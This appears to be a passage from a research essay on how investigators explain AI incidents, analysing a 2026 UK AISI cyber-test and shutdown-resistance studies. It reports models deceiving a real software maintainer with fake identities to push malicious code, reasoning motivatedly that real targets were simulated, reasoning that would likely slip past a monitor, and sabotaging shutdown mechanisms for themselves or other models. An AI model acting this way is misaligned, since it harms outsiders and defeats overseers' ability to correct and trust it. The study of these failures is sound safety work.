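In the prediction step for the database incident, a rater might take the agent's sentence about the ticket to mean that only the line about "stale" records leads to deletions. In the version with ten risky lines, that rater would predict correctly for about 49% of tickets, compared with 59% for someone who predicted a deletion every time. A rater who knew about the habit and could recognize all ten lines would be right about 93% of the time. The sentence about the ticket would therefore do badly on this test even if raters found it more convincing.

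Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Arcuschin and colleagues automatically listed and measured causes, but only attributes of the input. Their method would need an extra step to record how often each attribute occurs. The prediction step has worked with language models as observers, but Hong and Roth's study was small, and how much explanations help people remains unclear from it. Lai and colleagues came closest to testing the last step when they used human judgments to filter the words that a standard method had identified as influential. None of these studies tested whether people choose a different cause after seeing measured effects and making predictions.

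To test the whole procedure, researchers could give two groups of annotators the same logs and have only one group follow the four steps. They could then fix the cause each group named, run the agent on new tickets, and count the remaining failures.

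## Explanations given for real AI incidents

After an incident, investigators have to explain why an AI system did what it did, and they can sometimes test an explanation by rerunning the model under changed conditions. In the cases in this section, investigators named several causes but tested only some of them. Nobody varied how rare or forbidden a cause was, so the cases show which causes investigators named but not why they picked them.

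### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to the institute's August *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organizations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

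Two further analyses appeared on October 23: UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The table sorts the explanations the two organizations gave.

| Kind of cause | UK AISI, August | UK AISI, October | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings people controlled | Open internet, safeguards off, weak monitoring, faulty task instructions in some runs, no instruction against deceiving people | Test security, which the institute dealt with separately | Open internet, safeguards off |
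| The model's conduct | Persistence with a hard task | Failure to respect limits | "A severe form of dishonesty" |
| The model's beliefs | Unclear | Unfounded statements that the targets were simulated | Replays with added evidence that the targets were real |

The phrase about dishonesty in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the breach of a norm but doesn't explain why the model committed it.

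In August, the institute wrote that its design choices had "enabled" the behavior to some degree, but that "fundamentally" the agent acted to complete its task. This is close to Byrne's distinction between enablers and causes, with the design choices as the enabler and the agent's pursuit of its goal as the cause.

The institute named open internet access as a cause even though every run had it. Cheng and Novick's work suggests that people overlook a factor that never varies, but the institute could compare these runs with its other evaluations, where it already restricted network access. It was also writing a formal incident report, which probably encourages a longer list of causes than a casual answer would.

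The clearest difference within the 122 runs was between models. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models never did so in their combined 44 runs.

The faulty instructions are an unusual factor of the kind people tend to pick as a cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that some instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it didn't accept this as a full explanation, because agents also acted against outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

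### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 resumed the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet.

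With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. If the true rate had fallen to 89%, the model would still continue in all 25 replays about one time in twenty, so the experiment could have missed a small drop but not a large one.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 direct questions from the same starting points. Once they had given it about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. The questions and the continued attacks came from separate trials, as Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out, so the model didn't acknowledge the harm each time and then go ahead anyway.

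Telling the model not to attack worked much better than only giving it information. When the researchers added a section with this instruction to the 16 clarifications, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The lack of a clear prohibition was therefore causally relevant at that point in the run. The experiment doesn't show whether the prohibition would have worked without the clarifications.

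The replay is harder to interpret as evidence about the model's beliefs. The clarifications changed the information the model was given, but they may not have changed what it believed. Even with all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more and more often as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this increase. Another model judged that what Mythos 5 saw in those runs counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 cases and supported a link in only 1.

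Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended on what would let it continue its task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers also have such files. They found no clearly bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Tech Times UK reports that the institute nevertheless couldn't establish whether the reasoning caused the attack or only justified a plan already under way.

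The institute's replay began after Mythos 5 had taken its first steps against the maintainer, so the replay can't rule out that a mistaken belief helped start the attack. In Anthropic's own replays from the middle or later stages of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 2% of cases, and in a separate test with evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5%. But XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks.

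When a model claims that its target is simulated, it is also explaining its own behavior, and accepting that explanation can do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. An overseer who believed a false statement about the situation could be misled in the same way, even without a preference for abnormal causes.

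### Testing other models, but not their training

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the problem went beyond one run by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the results were fabricated. But the difference between Mythos 5 and most of the others is too large for the test settings alone to explain.

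The researchers suspect that training favored models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They call their evidence fairly indirect because they had no details of the training. Their explanation partly contradicts the earlier prediction that overseers who can edit a model's input but not retrain it will leave training out of their explanations. The institute did mention training, but it could run experiments only on the text it could change.

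The two organizations also disagree about why newer Claude models attacked less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models recognized the test. The possibility that the task was an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models showed much more awareness of that possibility.

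Each organization has an interest in how the incident is explained. Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits if people believe its training has improved. The institute chose the settings, so it has a reason to emphasize the model's role. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, which draws attention to the testers' choices. But Anthropic later condemned the model's conduct, and the institute admitted that its settings had played a part. Both have agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the evidence.

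### When internet access was a mistake

Anthropic had already reported similar incidents in its own security tests. In these tests, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

People chose different causes for these incidents:

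- Anthropic's first account, from July, emphasized belief. Claude had been given false information, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.
- The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* named the configuration error and wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out."
- *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a reply to the July account, objected that a model's stated beliefs are a poor defense if motivated reasoning produced them.
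- Anthropic's September assessment kept the configuration error but, as Järviniemi and colleagues describe it, also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

The first and third explanations give different causes for the same belief. If the prompt produced the belief, correcting the prompt should prevent a repeat. If the model's drive to finish its task helped produce it, the model may reach the same conclusion after a truthful prompt, as Mythos 5 did in the institute's test.

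Press coverage of the two sets of incidents fits supersession. Mythos 5 had internet access in both, deliberately in the institute's test and by accident in Anthropic's. Tech Times UK put the AI's lack of mercy in its headline about the deliberate case, while The Next Web blamed the configuration for the accidental one. An accident is abnormal, so it should make the model look like less of a cause. But the model may also have been judged less harshly in the accidental case with good reason, because it had been told in its prompt that nothing outside was real. Two articles from different outlets aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

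Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. This turned up the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. But the number of incidents isn't enough to estimate how likely a model is to attack. We would also need to know how often models had access to a real target and left it alone.

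### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behavior, ran experiments in which it gave models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. One explanation is that they were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and misjudged which instruction took priority.

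Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. They then changed the prompt to say that complying with a shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared.

The effect of changing the prompt is better evidence than the reasoning, which might not reflect what drove the behavior. It shows that unclear priorities contributed to the resistance, but not that they were the only cause. Resistance may also require a strong tendency to finish tasks, which the new prompt could have left in place.

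Other models responded differently to clearer instructions. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade strengthened the instruction to allow shutdown in steps, finally stating that it came before "literally any other instruction". This reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. If ambiguity had been the whole cause for these models, the clearest instruction should have ended the resistance.

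Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that the instruction's position mattered as well as its clarity. Models were less likely to obey it when it appeared in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. An investigator who tried only one position could therefore misjudge how much a clear instruction helps.

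Prompts may also matter less for some kinds of resistance. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that another Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts lacked language stressing the model's goal. The team said businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect *other* models from shutdown without it. For example, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of positive interactions with.

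### Choosing a cause that someone can change

After the July incident, UK AISI planned tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task had a permitted solution. Focusing on the causes these measures address was sensible for an organization that has to prevent a repeat. Blocking access to outside systems protects people even if nobody understands why the model attacked those systems, and the institute can do it without retraining anything. Likewise, a developer who can stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown by adding a sentence to the prompt has good reason to add it.

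A company that wants its agent to have internet access can't solve the problem by removing that access, so it needs to know what the model tends to do with it. The simulated challenges are more useful for this than the list of faulty settings, although the attack rates alone can mislead. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both attempted delivery in 0% of runs, but GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attempting it were mostly practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack when the obstacles are gone. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility, and researchers could test it by rerunning both models in the same scenarios with the obstacles removed.
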